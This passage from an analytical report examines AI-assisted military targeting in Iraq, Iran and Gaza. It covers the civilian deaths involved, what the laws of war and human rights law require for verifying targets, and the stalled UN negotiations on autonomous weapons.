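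The military accepted responsibility in stages. In late 2024 it concluded that the strike had "more likely than not" killed two civilians. In January 2025 it sent al-Rawi's family a condolence letter, and in July the Pentagon confirmed that one man had died. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), a joint investigation with The Independent, examined whether AI had played a part. A Central Command spokesperson first replied that an internal investigation had found "no indication that AI was used at any point". The command later said it had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was among those Moore had described.

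The replies are hard to reconcile, because an investigation can't rule out AI if the investigators had no way to tell whether it was used. Airwars, which has reviewed hundreds of American assessments of civilian harm, says that none of them examined the technology used to choose the target. Airwars is therefore right to put a question mark in its headline. Moore's statement makes AI assistance likely, but no public evidence links it to that car.

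Even correctly identifying the car might not have saved al-Rawi, who seems to have been a bystander. To protect him, a person or program would have had to notice a man standing beside the target before the weapon hit.

### The campaign in Iran

On 28 February 2026, the United States and Israel attacked Iran. They struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds, and 13,000 within a month, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). Airwars found that the first days of bombing hit far more sites than any other recent American or Israeli campaign.

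The Maven Smart System supported this pace at several points. Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* cites the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, who said the system combined sensor data, identified the American unit best placed to strike each target, and generated plans of attack, including the direction of approach and the munitions. Much of this work starts after someone has accepted a target, so it can increase the number of strikes without improving target identification.

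The White House claimed that every target was a legitimate military one, although The New York Times and other outlets reported visible destruction of civilian facilities. Iranian authorities put the dead at more than 1,200 by 10 March, but that figure doesn't separate civilians from soldiers, so it can't be used to calculate civilian deaths per strike. Even if 99.9% of 13,000 targets were correct, 13 would be wrong.

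Faster targeting did not bring a quick end to the war in Iran, though some of its supporters expect it to save lives by shortening wars. Nearly nine months after the first strikes, Iranian forces were still attacking American troops in the region and tankers in the Strait of Hormuz. Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". The war doesn't show that speed prolonged the fighting, because a slower campaign might have lasted just as long.

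### The school in Minab

One of the first day's strikes hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Amnesty International put the death toll at 156, including more than 120 children, while Iranian state media reported 182 dead. Just Security explains that the school shares a block with buildings used by the naval arm of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, and that those buildings are lawful targets. Amnesty found that guided weapons directly hit the school and 12 structures in the adjacent compound.

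A UN fact-finding mission reached the same view in September. It rejected the possibility that a missile meant for the base had hit the school by accident (Anzalone, *UN Report*, 2026). The attackers had aimed at the building, though that does not establish that they knew it was a school. The mission found that the United States "failed in its obligation to do everything feasible to verify" the target (Lotz, *UN mission finds reasonable grounds to believe U.S. committed war crimes*, 2026) and judged that American forces had acted recklessly (Ynetnews, *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes*, 2026).

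The United States had not formally accepted responsibility by then. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, had told Congress in May that the attack "correlated" with an American strike, and Trump said in June that "nobody did that on purpose". Associated Press (2026) quotes an unnamed US official who said the military had evidence almost immediately that the site had been hit. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reports that members of Congress demanded the results of the Pentagon's inquiry in July. The public explanation of the error still comes mainly from leaks.

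The best-supported explanation for the strike is an outdated record. The New York Times reported that a preliminary military investigation found in March that the strike was probably based on old targeting data. WRTV's *Outdated intelligence blamed for US missile strike that killed 165* cites a US official and a second person briefed on the findings. People familiar with the matter told The Washington Post (2026) that the likely cause was an intelligence error on the target list. Satellite images showed that the site had been converted into a school. The error resembles the one about Samir's warehouse.

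But people may have had a chance to catch the error. In July, three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target development platform had contained alerts about the age of the intelligence, and that officials had ignored repeated warnings to verify it again. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) says that officials ignored the warnings for "expediency", and that the sources believed this had directly contributed to the strike. If this account is right, an old record put the school on the target list, and it stayed there because officials decided not to check the record again. In CNN's report, as carried by Egypt Independent, another official described failures that went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps.

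No public evidence shows that software mistook the school for a military building. Officials told The New York Times (2026) in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error and that it was probably human error. Semafor's sources also blamed people. These were early, anonymous judgements, and some came from the government that had carried out the strike. They make a software misclassification less likely but don't rule it out, and they don't establish whether a program ranked the building, passed it on or matched it to a weapon. Publishing the target's history would settle these questions.

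Software could also have contributed indirectly, by making it possible to strike so many targets that checking them seemed too slow. But lack of time is a poor excuse. At half an hour per file, 50 analysts could recheck 1,000 targets in one ten-hour day. The US military had been collecting intelligence on Iran for decades and chose the date of the attack. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) treats the use of outdated intelligence as a failure to take all feasible precautions, and that criticism would apply equally if the officers had not used software.

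### Rules and software together in Gaza

In Gaza, the Israeli army issued an order loosening its casualty rules on 7 October 2023 and, by officers' accounts, gave sweeping approval to the use of the Lavender software about two weeks later. According to Airwars, Israeli officers have compared the Gospel to a "mass assassination factory" because it produced targets so quickly.

Those who blame the software and those who blame the rules often argue as if the deaths could be divided between them. Usually they can't, because the two multiply each other. Suppose that, as in the earlier example of the casualty limit, 30% of nominated men live with four civilians each and 70% with ten. An army could have a list of 50 names compiled by hand or 1,000 produced by software, and a limit of five civilian deaths or 15. If everyone in an attacked house dies, the civilian deaths are:

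| | Limit of 5 | Limit of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 names, compiled by hand | 60 | 410 |
| 1,000 names, from software | 1,200 | 8,200 |

Raising only the limit adds 350 deaths, lengthening only the list adds 1,140, and doing both adds 8,140. Most of the increase, 6,650 deaths, occurs only if the army does both, so it cannot be attributed to either change alone. Either a strict limit or a short list would have prevented those deaths.

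Casualty records alone are not enough to determine which cell of such a table an army was in. Gaza's health ministry has recorded tens of thousands of deaths without separating fighters from civilians, and the Israeli military has not published which strikes began with a software suggestion. Airwars notes that Israel has never officially accepted that it killed civilians in an AI-assisted strike.

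The military says it used a scoring tool in May 2021, before it loosened the rules. In the first two weeks of the 2023 war, the looser rules applied, but the army had not yet given Lavender sweeping approval. Comparing deaths per strike before and after each change might separate some of the effects. But the 2021 conflict was short, the ground invasion began in late October 2023, and the officers disagree about when the army bombed junior militants in large numbers. Even a sharp rise in deaths at the end of October would have several possible causes.

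Even if the tools improved identification, they did not prevent killing on a very large scale, which matters for the claim that they protect civilians. The officers' accounts suggest why. An officer can correctly identify a junior militant and still bomb his house with ten relatives inside. Better identification protects those relatives only if the rules forbid the attack.

### What supports a protective effect?

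The argument that software could protect civilians begins with the human errors described earlier, in which attackers overlooked civilians or mistook them for fighters. Software that detected people near a target, or warned that a building was a school, would address those errors.

Minab may provide the best recent evidence that software can help protect civilians when people heed it. If CNN's sources are right, the platform's alerts correctly warned that the intelligence was too old, and acting on them could have saved more than 150 people. But this would not show that the software now in use does protect civilians.

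Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, reported by Bloomberg in 2024, showing that Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's accuracy fell below 30%. These figures predate much of the recent progress in computer vision, and Maven could well outperform analysts in a new comparison. The useful comparison, though, is between analysts working with and without the software. A program that is less accurate than people overall can still help if it catches things they miss.

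Nobody has published a comparison showing that a force using targeting software killed fewer civilians, or more, than it would have killed without the software under the same rules. Barisha shows that extra detection can contribute to deaths, and the campaign in Iran shows how many strikes a force can now make, but neither shows how much the software changed the number of civilians killed.

### Records that would separate the software from the policy

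A useful record would begin before the strike. For each nomination, it would list the programs that contributed, with each one's version, score and threshold. It would also include the date of the latest evidence about how the target was being used, the casualty limit and standard of proof in force at the time, any warnings, and how each reviewer responded to them. After the strike, investigators would add who had died and how they knew.

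Some of this information already exists. In 2025, the director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency acknowledged that the agency used AI so routinely that it had created a standard disclosure for intelligence products made with it. If staff had copied that label into the strike record, Central Command could have looked up the answer to the question about al-Rawi.

The record would also have to include rejected nominations and cancelled attacks. A count of deaths misses the clearest examples of protection, which are strikes prevented by a warning. It also misses cases in which software suggested a school as a target and an analyst rejected it.

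With such records, researchers could compare units that receive the software at different times. Suppose two commands loosen their rules on the same day, but only one has the software. Deaths per strike rise from 0.40 to 0.60 in the command with the software and from 0.40 to 0.55 in the other. If the two were fighting in similar conditions, the looser rules would account for an increase of 0.15 and the software for about 0.05. A military could also run a randomized experiment where lives are not at stake, in exercises or on old files whose outcome is known, by showing the software's output to a random half of the analysts.

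Researchers would need about 900 strikes with the software and 900 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from one harmful strike in seven to one in ten, by the usual statistical standards. The two periods in Airwars' Somalia data contain 217 strikes in total. The Iran campaign reached 13,000 targets in its first month, but the Pentagon holds the files on them.

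## Is it lawful to attack on the strength of an inference?

The law of war judges attackers largely by what they knew, and could have found out, before they fired, so a death toll can't show by itself whether an attack was lawful. An army that kills a civilian by mistake may have complied with the law, while one that fires on a guess may have broken it even if the person killed turns out to be a fighter. The legality of the strike on Samir therefore depends on how good the inference about him was and how hard anyone tried to check it.

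### Whom an army may attack

The most detailed rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. An army may attack enemy combatants, meaning members of a state's armed forces other than medics and chaplains, whether they are fighting or asleep. It may not attack them if they surrender or are too badly wounded to fight. Article 51 protects civilians from attack "unless and for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities". A farmer who plants a bomb loses that protection while planting it and, on the usual reading, on the way there and back.

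Members of armed groups are harder to classify because the treaty doesn't define direct participation. In 2009 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) proposed that an army may attack a member at any time only if that person's continuing role is to fight. Rosenzweig and Pacholska report fierce criticism of this test and say the prevailing view now treats members of an armed group much like soldiers. If Samir only repaired phones for paying customers, he was a civilian under either view. If he had joined the group and ran its payroll, the ICRC's test would protect him, but the broader view might not.

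Two further rules deal with uncertainty. Under Article 50, if there is doubt about whether someone is a civilian, "that person shall be considered to be a civilian". Article 57 requires those who plan or decide on an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is lawful. Feasible means practically possible in the circumstances, so a commander may consider danger to scouts or a shortage of drones. The states that negotiated the treaty rejected a draft requiring attackers to "ensure" that every target was lawful, because they thought this unrealistic.

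Britain, Ukraine and Russia have ratified the protocol, and the United States, Israel, Iran, India, Pakistan and Turkey have not. The protocol also mainly covers wars between states. But many of its rules are customary law, which binds even states that have not ratified the treaty, and Sari counts the duty to verify among them. The presumption of civilian status is less firmly established as custom. The Pentagon used to deny that it was part of customary law, but in July 2023 revised its manual to tell commanders to presume that people are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise. None of these rules makes an exception for software, and the ICRC's *Frequently asked questions* on military AI includes decision-support systems among the technologies the law covers.

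### What verification requires

Verification concerns a particular person or object, not a category. Sari explains that knowing rocket launchers are lawful targets isn't enough if the object on the screen might be a lorry. In the case of Dragomir Milošević, a Bosnian Serb general, appeals judges at the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that the kind of zone hit did not make attacks lawful. They required a case-by-case distinction between civilians and combatants. In 2006, Israel's Supreme Court similarly demanded "information which has been most thoroughly verified" before an attack on a civilian accused of taking part in hostilities. That ruling binds the Israeli army even though the protocol does not.

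Sari divides the duty into four tasks: gathering information, judging its reliability, deciding whether the target fits a legal category, and confirming that the person about to be hit is the one the information concerns. In Samir's case, the air force did the first task and part of the fourth, by following his phone home. Nobody checked whether the SIM cards supported the model's inference, and the software's label replaced a legal decision.

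Denmark's military manual calls for several types of information, preferably independent of one another. Samir's file lists SIM cards, calls and night journeys, but all three came from the phone network, so they amount to one type of information.

The duty also continues until the attack. Under the Danish and Norwegian manuals, even after putting someone on an approved target list, staff must keep reassessing the target against current intelligence. A planner who bombed Samir's warehouse in 2026 based on a 2021 file, without looking for anything newer, would fail that requirement.

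Who owes the duty is less clear when the important decisions were made early. Britain's manual places responsibility on anyone, from a commander-in-chief to a single soldier, who has any discretion in how the attack is carried out. That could plausibly include the officer who set the threshold of 80, even though he never saw Samir's name.

### Can a score ever be enough?

Some critics argue that a suspicion score can't justify an attack, however accurate the software is. A person becomes a lawful target through status, such as membership of an armed force, or conduct, such as firing a rocket. The score measures only resemblance, so someone must separately establish the person's status or conduct before an attack.

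The training labels can strengthen this argument. One of +972 Magazine's sources said that Lavender's training data included police and rescue workers. If so, a high score indicates resemblance to a group that an army may not lawfully attack as a whole. Brehm records the same objection to signature strikes, whose categories did not exactly match the legal definitions. According to Sari, the ICRC argues in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) that classifying people and objects depends on context and values and can't be reduced to a quantitative formula.

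Other lawyers reply that the law requires a reasonable belief and doesn't prescribe where it comes from. The appeals judges in the case of Radovan Karadžić, the wartime Bosnian Serb leader, asked whether the attacker could reasonably have believed, on the information available, that an object was contributing to military action. When Britain ratified the protocol, it declared that commanders have to decide on the information reasonably available to them from all sources. Rosenzweig and Pacholska call the law of war "technology-neutral". An informant's tip about Samir would also be an inference, and perhaps a less reliable one, since the informant might have a motive to lie, such as owing him money.

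The reply shows that "never" is too strong. Membership of a group that wears no uniform nearly always has to be inferred, and a score can be part of the evidence. But the belief still has to be about Samir's status, and an officer who sees only the number 83 knows just that a computer gave him a high score. To form a belief about his status, the officer would also need to know what the people in the training data had in common and how often the model is right about people with similar records.

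How much a match proves also depends on what the software is matching. Sari compares two Israeli weapons. The Harpy searches for enemy radars and identifies them by their transmissions, which are what make them a target. The SPICE-250 recognises objects by visual features it has learned, which are only a proxy for the legally relevant facts. A suspicion score is even further removed from those facts. Changing SIM cards, for example, isn't an act of war, and its value as evidence depends on why a person does it.

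### How certain must the attacker be?

States and courts describe the required certainty in different ways, which Sari collects:

| Source | Standard |
|---|---|
| ICRC commentary on the protocol | Even slight doubt requires more information |
| Britain | The person gets the benefit of a substantial doubt |
| Norway | The target is more likely than not to be lawful |
| France and Spain | Reasonable certainty |
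| United States | An honest belief in good faith, not mere speculation |
| Israel's Supreme Court, on civilians taking part in hostilities | Well-based information, with a heavy burden on the army |

Many lawyers reject the ICRC's version because some doubt nearly always remains in war. Norway's is the only version that translates directly into a percentage, anything above 50, but that threshold is awkward for software. If an army attacked 1,000 people, each 51% likely to be a fighter, it should expect to kill 490 civilians. The standard seems tolerable for a soldier deciding about one figure in a doorway, but applied to a whole list it would permit something close to random killing.

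Sari thinks the search for one fixed threshold is mistaken, because the necessary certainty depends on the military advantage and on what a misidentification would cost. The idea can be put as a formula. Let G be the value of stopping a fighter, H the harm of killing a civilian by mistake, and p the probability that the target is a fighter. The expected gain exceeds the expected harm only if

p > H / (G + H)

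If a man appears to be aiming a rocket at a crowded town, the gain from stopping him might equal the harm of attacking him by mistake, and the formula gives a threshold of 50%. If he is asleep at home and poses no immediate danger, the harm might be nine times the gain, which gives 90%. Nobody can measure G or H, and the law assigns them no numbers. But the formula shows why a single threshold shouldn't apply to everyone, since 80% would be needlessly strict for the first man and too lax for the second.

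The level of certainty required is also separate from the amount of checking required. If 90% of the names on a list are right, each name, including Samir's, is more likely than not to be a lawful target. An army could therefore meet Norway's standard for every name without reviewing anyone's file, but it would still break Article 57 if a longer check was feasible and nobody made it.

The most serious legal problem with the 20-second checks that +972 Magazine's sources described is whether a fuller check was feasible. The Israeli military denies that its rules allowed such brief checks. If they did, it would have to show that a fuller check wasn't feasible, which would be difficult for men it planned to bomb at home. It could argue that it had too few analysts for so many names, but it had made the list that long itself and could have attacked fewer people.

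### Can software judge proportionality?

Software can help assess expected civilian harm, one side of the proportionality test, by estimating how many people are in a building or how far a blast will reach. Errors in these estimates carry over into the legal decision. If the software estimates that five civilians are in a house when there are ten, a commander may reason well and still reach the wrong answer.

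Comparing expected civilian harm with the expected military advantage is hard to automate because the two have no common unit. Lawyers usually ask what a reasonable commander would have concluded with the same information. A model could learn to predict what commanders approve, but their approval doesn't prove that a strike was proportionate. If the commanders in the training data accepted 15 civilian deaths for each junior militant, the model would predict approval for new strikes at that ratio.

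Sari reports near universal agreement that proportionality is among the hardest rules to apply, and that AI systems can't yet make the value judgements it requires. Shany and Shereshevsky (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*, don't rule out that autonomous weapons could eventually apply the rule more accurately than people. That is plausible for extreme cases, such as levelling a full hospital to kill one sniper, where almost everyone would give the same answer. In borderline cases reasonable commanders disagree, so testers have no agreed answer to measure accuracy against. Software might be more useful for checking commanders' judgements, for example by flagging an estimate of civilian harm that omits the families sheltering next door.

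A fixed casualty limit doesn't replace the comparison either. It can be a useful ceiling, but a rule that accepts up to 15 deaths for any junior militant doesn't account for the advantage of killing this one. Doubt about identity makes the comparison worse still. If ten houses each hold one marked man and four relatives, and one of the ten men is really a civilian, the staff expect 40 civilian deaths but the strikes kill 41. Five of those civilians die in a house that offered no military advantage.

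### The human rights argument

Human rights law limits how a state may collect information about people and act on it. Brehm argues in four steps that algorithmic target construction conflicts with those limits well before the strike.

Storing data about someone's life interferes with their right to privacy, so a state has to justify it. In *Szabó and Vissy v. Hungary* (2016), the European Court of Human Rights accepted that governments would use advanced technology against terrorism, but objected to "the unlimited surveillance of a large number of citizens". Later that year, in *Tele2 Sverige*, the European Union's Court of Justice held that the fight against terrorism can't by itself justify keeping everyone's phone traffic and location data. Software that scores a whole population needs this kind of data.

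The next step is to sort people, treating a person as dangerous because of what other people did. In *Shimovolos v. Russia* (2011), the European Court of Human Rights ruled against Russia after police acted against a human rights activist because his name was in a surveillance database. In *Ostendorf v. Germany* (2013), the court upheld a man's preventive detention over football violence, partly because the police had not relied on his entry in a database of violent fans.

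The German Constitutional Court ruled in 2006 that a search like the one for terrorist "sleepers" required a "concrete threat" to national security or to someone's life, limb or freedom. The threat didn't have to be imminent, but the facts of the particular case had to make it sufficiently probable. The secrecy of the search, the linking of separate datasets and the risk of stigma also counted against it. The air force in Samir's case did its scoring secretly, using linked records, and knowing that an armed group controlled the town wouldn't have shown that he was a threat.

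Brehm's next objection is blindness to individual circumstances, which concerns how the state treats people as well as how often it makes mistakes. The main comparison is with automatic punishments. In *Woodson v. North Carolina* (1976), the US Supreme Court struck down a mandatory death penalty that treated convicted people as a "faceless, undifferentiated mass". The European Court has found against Bulgaria for automatically imposing a travel ban and against Italy for automatically withdrawing a passport. It seems strange if a state has to consider someone's circumstances before taking his passport but not before killing him.

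The last step in the argument is that people have no process for challenging their selection as targets. In *Latif v. Holder* (2014), an American federal court ruled that the procedure for contesting a place on the no-fly list was unconstitutional. Samir had no such procedure, didn't know he had a score, and couldn't show anyone his order book. Brehm also cites *Roman Zakharov v. Russia* (2015), in which the European Court allowed people to challenge secret surveillance without proving that it had affected them. By analogy, people who might fit the profile of an autonomous weapon in their area should be able to challenge its use. This is the most speculative part of the argument, because an army can't hold hearings for the people it is about to attack. An independent body could, however, examine the criteria beforehand.

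### How much of the argument survives in battle

Brehm accepts that the law of war allows attack by category. A soldier may shoot an enemy in uniform without asking whether that person is dangerous, and *Woodson* doesn't protect the enemy soldier. But this permission covers only people who actually belong to the category. It doesn't allow an army to use another category, such as people who change SIM cards often, to decide who belongs. When a man's membership is in question, as Samir's is, the duty to verify still requires the army to look at him as an individual.

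The larger objection is that the law of war displaces much of human rights law during combat. The International Court of Justice has held that where the two conflict, the more specialised rules take priority, which in battle usually means the law of war. The right to life forbids "arbitrary" killing, and the UN Human Rights Committee similarly considers that a killing that complies with the law of war is generally not arbitrary. For most strikes, the human rights question therefore depends on whether the attacker verified the target.

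Rosenzweig and Pacholska go further, arguing that the right to privacy doesn't apply to an attack abroad during active hostilities, because a state must first control the territory or the person, and the chaos of fighting prevents that. The European Court of Human Rights has since narrowed this exception. In *Ukraine and the Netherlands v. Russia* (July 2025), it held that Russia's planned attacks across Ukraine brought the people affected within Russia's jurisdiction. That ruling doesn't bind the United States or Israel, which aren't parties to the European Convention on Human Rights and have long disputed that their human rights obligations apply abroad.

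Rosenzweig and Pacholska point out that even where the right to privacy applies, it protects only against arbitrary or unlawful interference, and that verifying targets takes priority. The two bodies of law conflict here, because less surveillance might have kept Samir off the list, but once he was on it, more information could have saved him.

Shany and Shereshevsky see a larger role for human rights law. They argue that it can govern matters on which the law of war is silent, as some scholars already say it does for data protection, and that it may require meaningful human control of autonomous weapons. They are mainly concerned with preserving a soldier's freedom to spare someone the law permits him to kill. They don't extend the argument to decision-support systems, because an officer can still refuse a recommendation. That test is easy to meet, since they consider only the officer's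 formal ability to choose and not the pressure on him. They also doubt that states will accept their reading.

Brehm's argument is therefore strongest away from the fighting, where a state controls the territory and can arrest a suspect. The collection and scoring of data in the West Bank, which reportedly lead mostly to arrests, fit that description better than an airstrike in Gaza does. Outside the conduct of hostilities, the state may kill only as a last resort, and a high score can't show that killing was the only option left. In a working paper for the UN talks on autonomous weapons, the ICRC (2026) warned that using such weapons against people for law enforcement would probably be incompatible with the last-resort rule.

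### Attacking a recognised face

According to Rosenzweig and Pacholska, no rule of the law of war forbids facial recognition as such, so its legality depends on how an army uses it. It would rarely matter in a war between uniformed armies, because a soldier is a lawful target regardless of identity. It also doesn't help with a civilian who joins the fighting for an afternoon, because only that person's conduct counts. It becomes important when an army believes it already knows who belongs to an armed group and needs to find them. Rosenzweig and Pacholska warn that this could lead an army to kill people for what they did in the past, after they have stopped being a threat, even though the law doesn't permit attacks as punishment.

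Rosenzweig and Pacholska compare two operations. In one, a drone's software recognises a man and a commander orders soldiers to attack him. In the other, an armed drone recognises a woman and kills her without human approval. They see no legal difference between the two if the soldiers attack at once without further checks, because a human adds a safeguard only by corroborating the match.

They also suggest that this safeguard may be unnecessary if the images are good, the attack is urgent and the software recognises faces more reliably than people, whose accuracy they put at 97.53%. But that comparison covers only the match, and they assume from the start that the person sought is a lawful target, which is the hardest thing to establish in a case like Samir's. In Gaza, for example, the software recognised Mosab Abu Toha correctly, but he disputed the accusation in his file.

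Searching a crowd for one man also runs into the base-rate problem. If a drone scans a crowd of 2,000 faces with a false match rate of one in 10,000, it will produce 0.2 false matches on average. If the man is present in one crowd in five and the software recognizes him nine times in ten, it will produce an average of 0.18 correct matches per crowd. More than half the alerts would then be wrong, even though the software correctly rules out 99.99% of strangers.

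If a false match leads an army to kill the wrong fighter, Rosenzweig and Pacholska see no obvious violation. If it kills a civilian, the lawfulness of the attack depends on whether the attackers did everything feasible to verify the target. They add that using a system known to be too unreliable could breach the attacker's duty of care and make the killing arbitrary.

### What a commander has to know

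A state can break the duty to verify without any individual having committed a crime, because criminal responsibility depends on what a particular person knew and intended. Under Article 86 of the protocol, superiors can be responsible for their subordinates' violations "if they knew, or had information which should have enabled them to conclude" that a violation was happening or about to happen, and did not do what they feasibly could to prevent it. The rule applies to a commander who learns that officers are approving names without checking them and lets them continue. Software does not count as a subordinate under this rule. A commander who personally approves a strike is directly responsible for that decision.

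Recklessness means knowingly taking a serious and unjustified risk. In the case of Stanislav Galić, another Bosnian Serb general, the Yugoslavia tribunal held that recklessness, but not negligence, could make an attack on civilians a war crime. Judges at the International Criminal Court have generally read its statute as requiring more than awareness of a risk, so a reckless commander might be guilty under the tribunal's standard but not under the ICC's.

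Whether attacking a civilian was an honest mistake, careless or reckless depends on facts about the software that ordinary targeting records may not contain. If an officer knows that testers found the system accurate on similar people, reads the file and finds nothing wrong, then attacking a civilian is an honest mistake. An officer who never asks what the score means is careless. If an officer knows that militants often give their phones to relatives, but approves a strike without listening to an available recording of the user's voice, the officer has chosen to ignore a specific danger they had recognised, which is much closer to recklessness. The same is true of dismissing a warning that the intelligence is out of date, as officials reportedly did before the strike on the school in Minab.

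The case is harder when an officer knows only that 10% of a list is wrong. The officer then knows that some of the people on it are civilians, but has no particular reason to doubt the person being targeted. A court would probably have to ask whether the risk was justified, which would depend on whether there was time for a better check and what the army would have lost by waiting.

Armies have said little about the standard they expect. An article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional forum, describes a commander who has 90 seconds to approve a strike that an ally's model has recommended with a confidence of 0.94. The article argues that published Australian doctrine doesn't explain how to apply the law in that situation. It proposes that a legal officer first ask whether the target is lawful on the evidence the unit holds independently of the AI. If the officer can't answer yes,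 the unit hasn't verified the target itself.

### Why an investigation needs the software's record

The European Court requires an effective, independent investigation when state agents kill someone, and held in *Al-Skeini v. United Kingdom* (2011) that this duty continues in armed conflict. The investigation must be able to establish whether the force was justified. Brehm relies partly on this duty in demanding that people be able to explain an algorithmic decision. Brehm argues that killing with technology that makes such an investigation impossible from the outset violates the right to life.

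When an officer uses a decision-support system, much of the evidence investigators need is whatever appeared on the officer's screen. They have to judge the decision by the information available at the time, and they can't recover it by rerunning Samir's file if engineers have since retrained the model or somebody has corrected the SIM card data. They might get a score of 43 and wrongly conclude that the reviewer had ignored a low number. The Cove article proposes that units record these details for each AI-derived strike, along with any doubts about the training data, and such a record could help clear an officer as well as convict one.

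Without such a record, investigators may be unable to establish whether software played any part, as in the case of Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi. Some courts hold such gaps against the state. In *Velásquez Rodríguez v. Honduras* (1988), which concerned a man who had disappeared, the Inter-American Court of Human Rights drew conclusions in the victim's favour where the government had failed to explain what happened. An army that had kept no record of why it marked Samir could lose the case for that reason before a court that took this approach.

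## Which rules require a person to decide?

The law of war requires attackers to verify their targets, but it doesn't specify which steps a person must carry out. Several newer rules call for human judgement or control, but most of them apply only to weapons that can attack by themselves. An officer approved the strike on Samir, so those rules would hardly affect it.

### American policy

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomy in weapons is Directive 3000.09. Under the 2023 version, designers must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive covers autonomous weapons and semi-autonomous ones, which attack only targets an operator has selected. It doesn't cover systems that aren't weapons. A drone that chose Samir by itself would normally have needed approval from senior officials before development and again before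 use, but a database that only proposed his name to an analyst wouldn't have needed either approval.

One earlier American rule did cover software that only gives advice. In October 2024, the Biden administration barred agencies from using AI to estimate civilian casualties before an attack unless they had tested it rigorously and had its results overseen by trained staff. President Trump rescinded that guidance on 5 June 2026 in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which also gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09. The deadline passed on 3 September. Later that month the government had still not published a new version, according to Tan (2026), in *US and Russia Reported to Have Weakened Safety Clauses in UN Talks on AI Weapons*, a Chinese-language article for the state news agency Xinhua.

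The memorandum requires military AI to be "controllable", which it defines as being able to monitor a system and take corrective action. An officer who could pause the scoring program after a run of bad results would have control in this sense without making a decision about Samir. The memorandum also holds commanders accountable for respecting civil liberties, but it lists only the protections of the US Constitution and the privacy of American citizens.

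The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy is mainly about adopting the technology faster. It includes a project to develop AI agents for decision support, from planning campaigns to executing the kill chain, and directs officials to include permission for "any lawful use" in AI contracts. In October, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the command's planners received near-term deadlines two months later.

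In responding to the Iran campaign, Congress addressed target recommendations mainly through the September hearing on human approval. Oliverio reports that critics' concern extends beyond weapons that can select and engage targets. A hearing can put that view on record, but it doesn't require an officer to do anything.

### Two sets of talks at the United Nations

The UN General Assembly has taken up military AI broadly, including decision support. A December 2024 resolution asked the secretary-general to collect states' views, and a later one, 80/58, led to informal exchanges in Geneva in June 2026. Governments, campaigners and others could discuss target recommendations there but could not make rules. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a briefing for the meeting, criticises earlier international declarations for relying on abstract language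 about "responsibility", which can obscure states' existing duties.

Binding rules could come from the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty to which states can add protocols on particular weapons. Its expert group, the GGE on LAWS, has discussed only autonomous weapons. The draft definition in the group's *Rolling text* (2025) describes weapons combined with other technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention, so it doesn't cover software that only recommends targets.

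In September 2026 the group's chair said for the record that whether a system counts as an autonomous weapon depends on its capability, not its purpose or primary function, according to an automatic transcript on the United Nations website. On that reading, a platform that can pass a drone's coordinates straight to a gun, which then fires, would seem to count even if its operators normally keep on a setting that asks for approval. Lavender, as its users described it, wouldn't count because it can't fire anything.

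The chair also distinguished between a group of targets that people have picked and a category from which the system picks. An officer who assigns a drone five particular trucks at a depot has chosen the targets, but one who tells it to attack anyone with a suspicion score above 80 has chosen only a category, so the drone would count as autonomous. So would the weapon Brehm worried about, which carries a profile into battle. Turkey added its understanding that references to human judgement create no new legal standard and don't require constant human control.

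On the last day of those September talks, the United States and Russia forced the removal of a requirement for people to review targets selected by AI, according to a Washington Post report cited in IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026). Tan, citing the same report, says the two countries also removed requirements for systems to be predictable and reliable, and that each brought about ten lawyers, who made changes faster than small delegations could follow.

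The review requirement came closer than any other clause to requiring a person to decide. Read literally, it would have ended much of the autonomy it was meant to regulate, since a weapon that has to wait for someone to check its target no longer operates autonomously. It would still have done little for Samir, because someone did review his file.

### What the November conference decided

On 29 October, 163 countries voted in a General Assembly committee for the convention's members to "advance to negotiations" on an autonomous weapons instrument. Nine abstained, and the United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against, according to Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*. Fewer countries are committed to binding rules; the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 that supported or were open to them.

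But the convention's 128 member states decide by consensus, so any of them can block a text. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the wording weakened hour by hour at their November review conference. At about two in the morning on the last night, the draft mandate was to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, after Russian objections, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the draft no longer mentioned prohibitions.

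The expert group now has 2027 and 2028 to draft an instrument, and states will decide afterwards whether to make it binding. According to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), the Swiss president of the conference called this a "significant step forward", while the ICRC regretted that states had not agreed on a clear mandate for binding rules. The ICRC's assessment is more convincing, because after more than ten years of talks the states still haven't agreed to negotiate a treaty.

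Løvold concludes that governments wanting rules will have to pursue them elsewhere. States banned anti-personnel landmines that way in 1997, but neither the United States nor Russia joined the treaty. The countries with the most advanced autonomous weapons would probably not join a similar treaty on those weapons, and if it kept the current definition, it would not cover target recommendations.

### What Trump and Xi are said to have agreed

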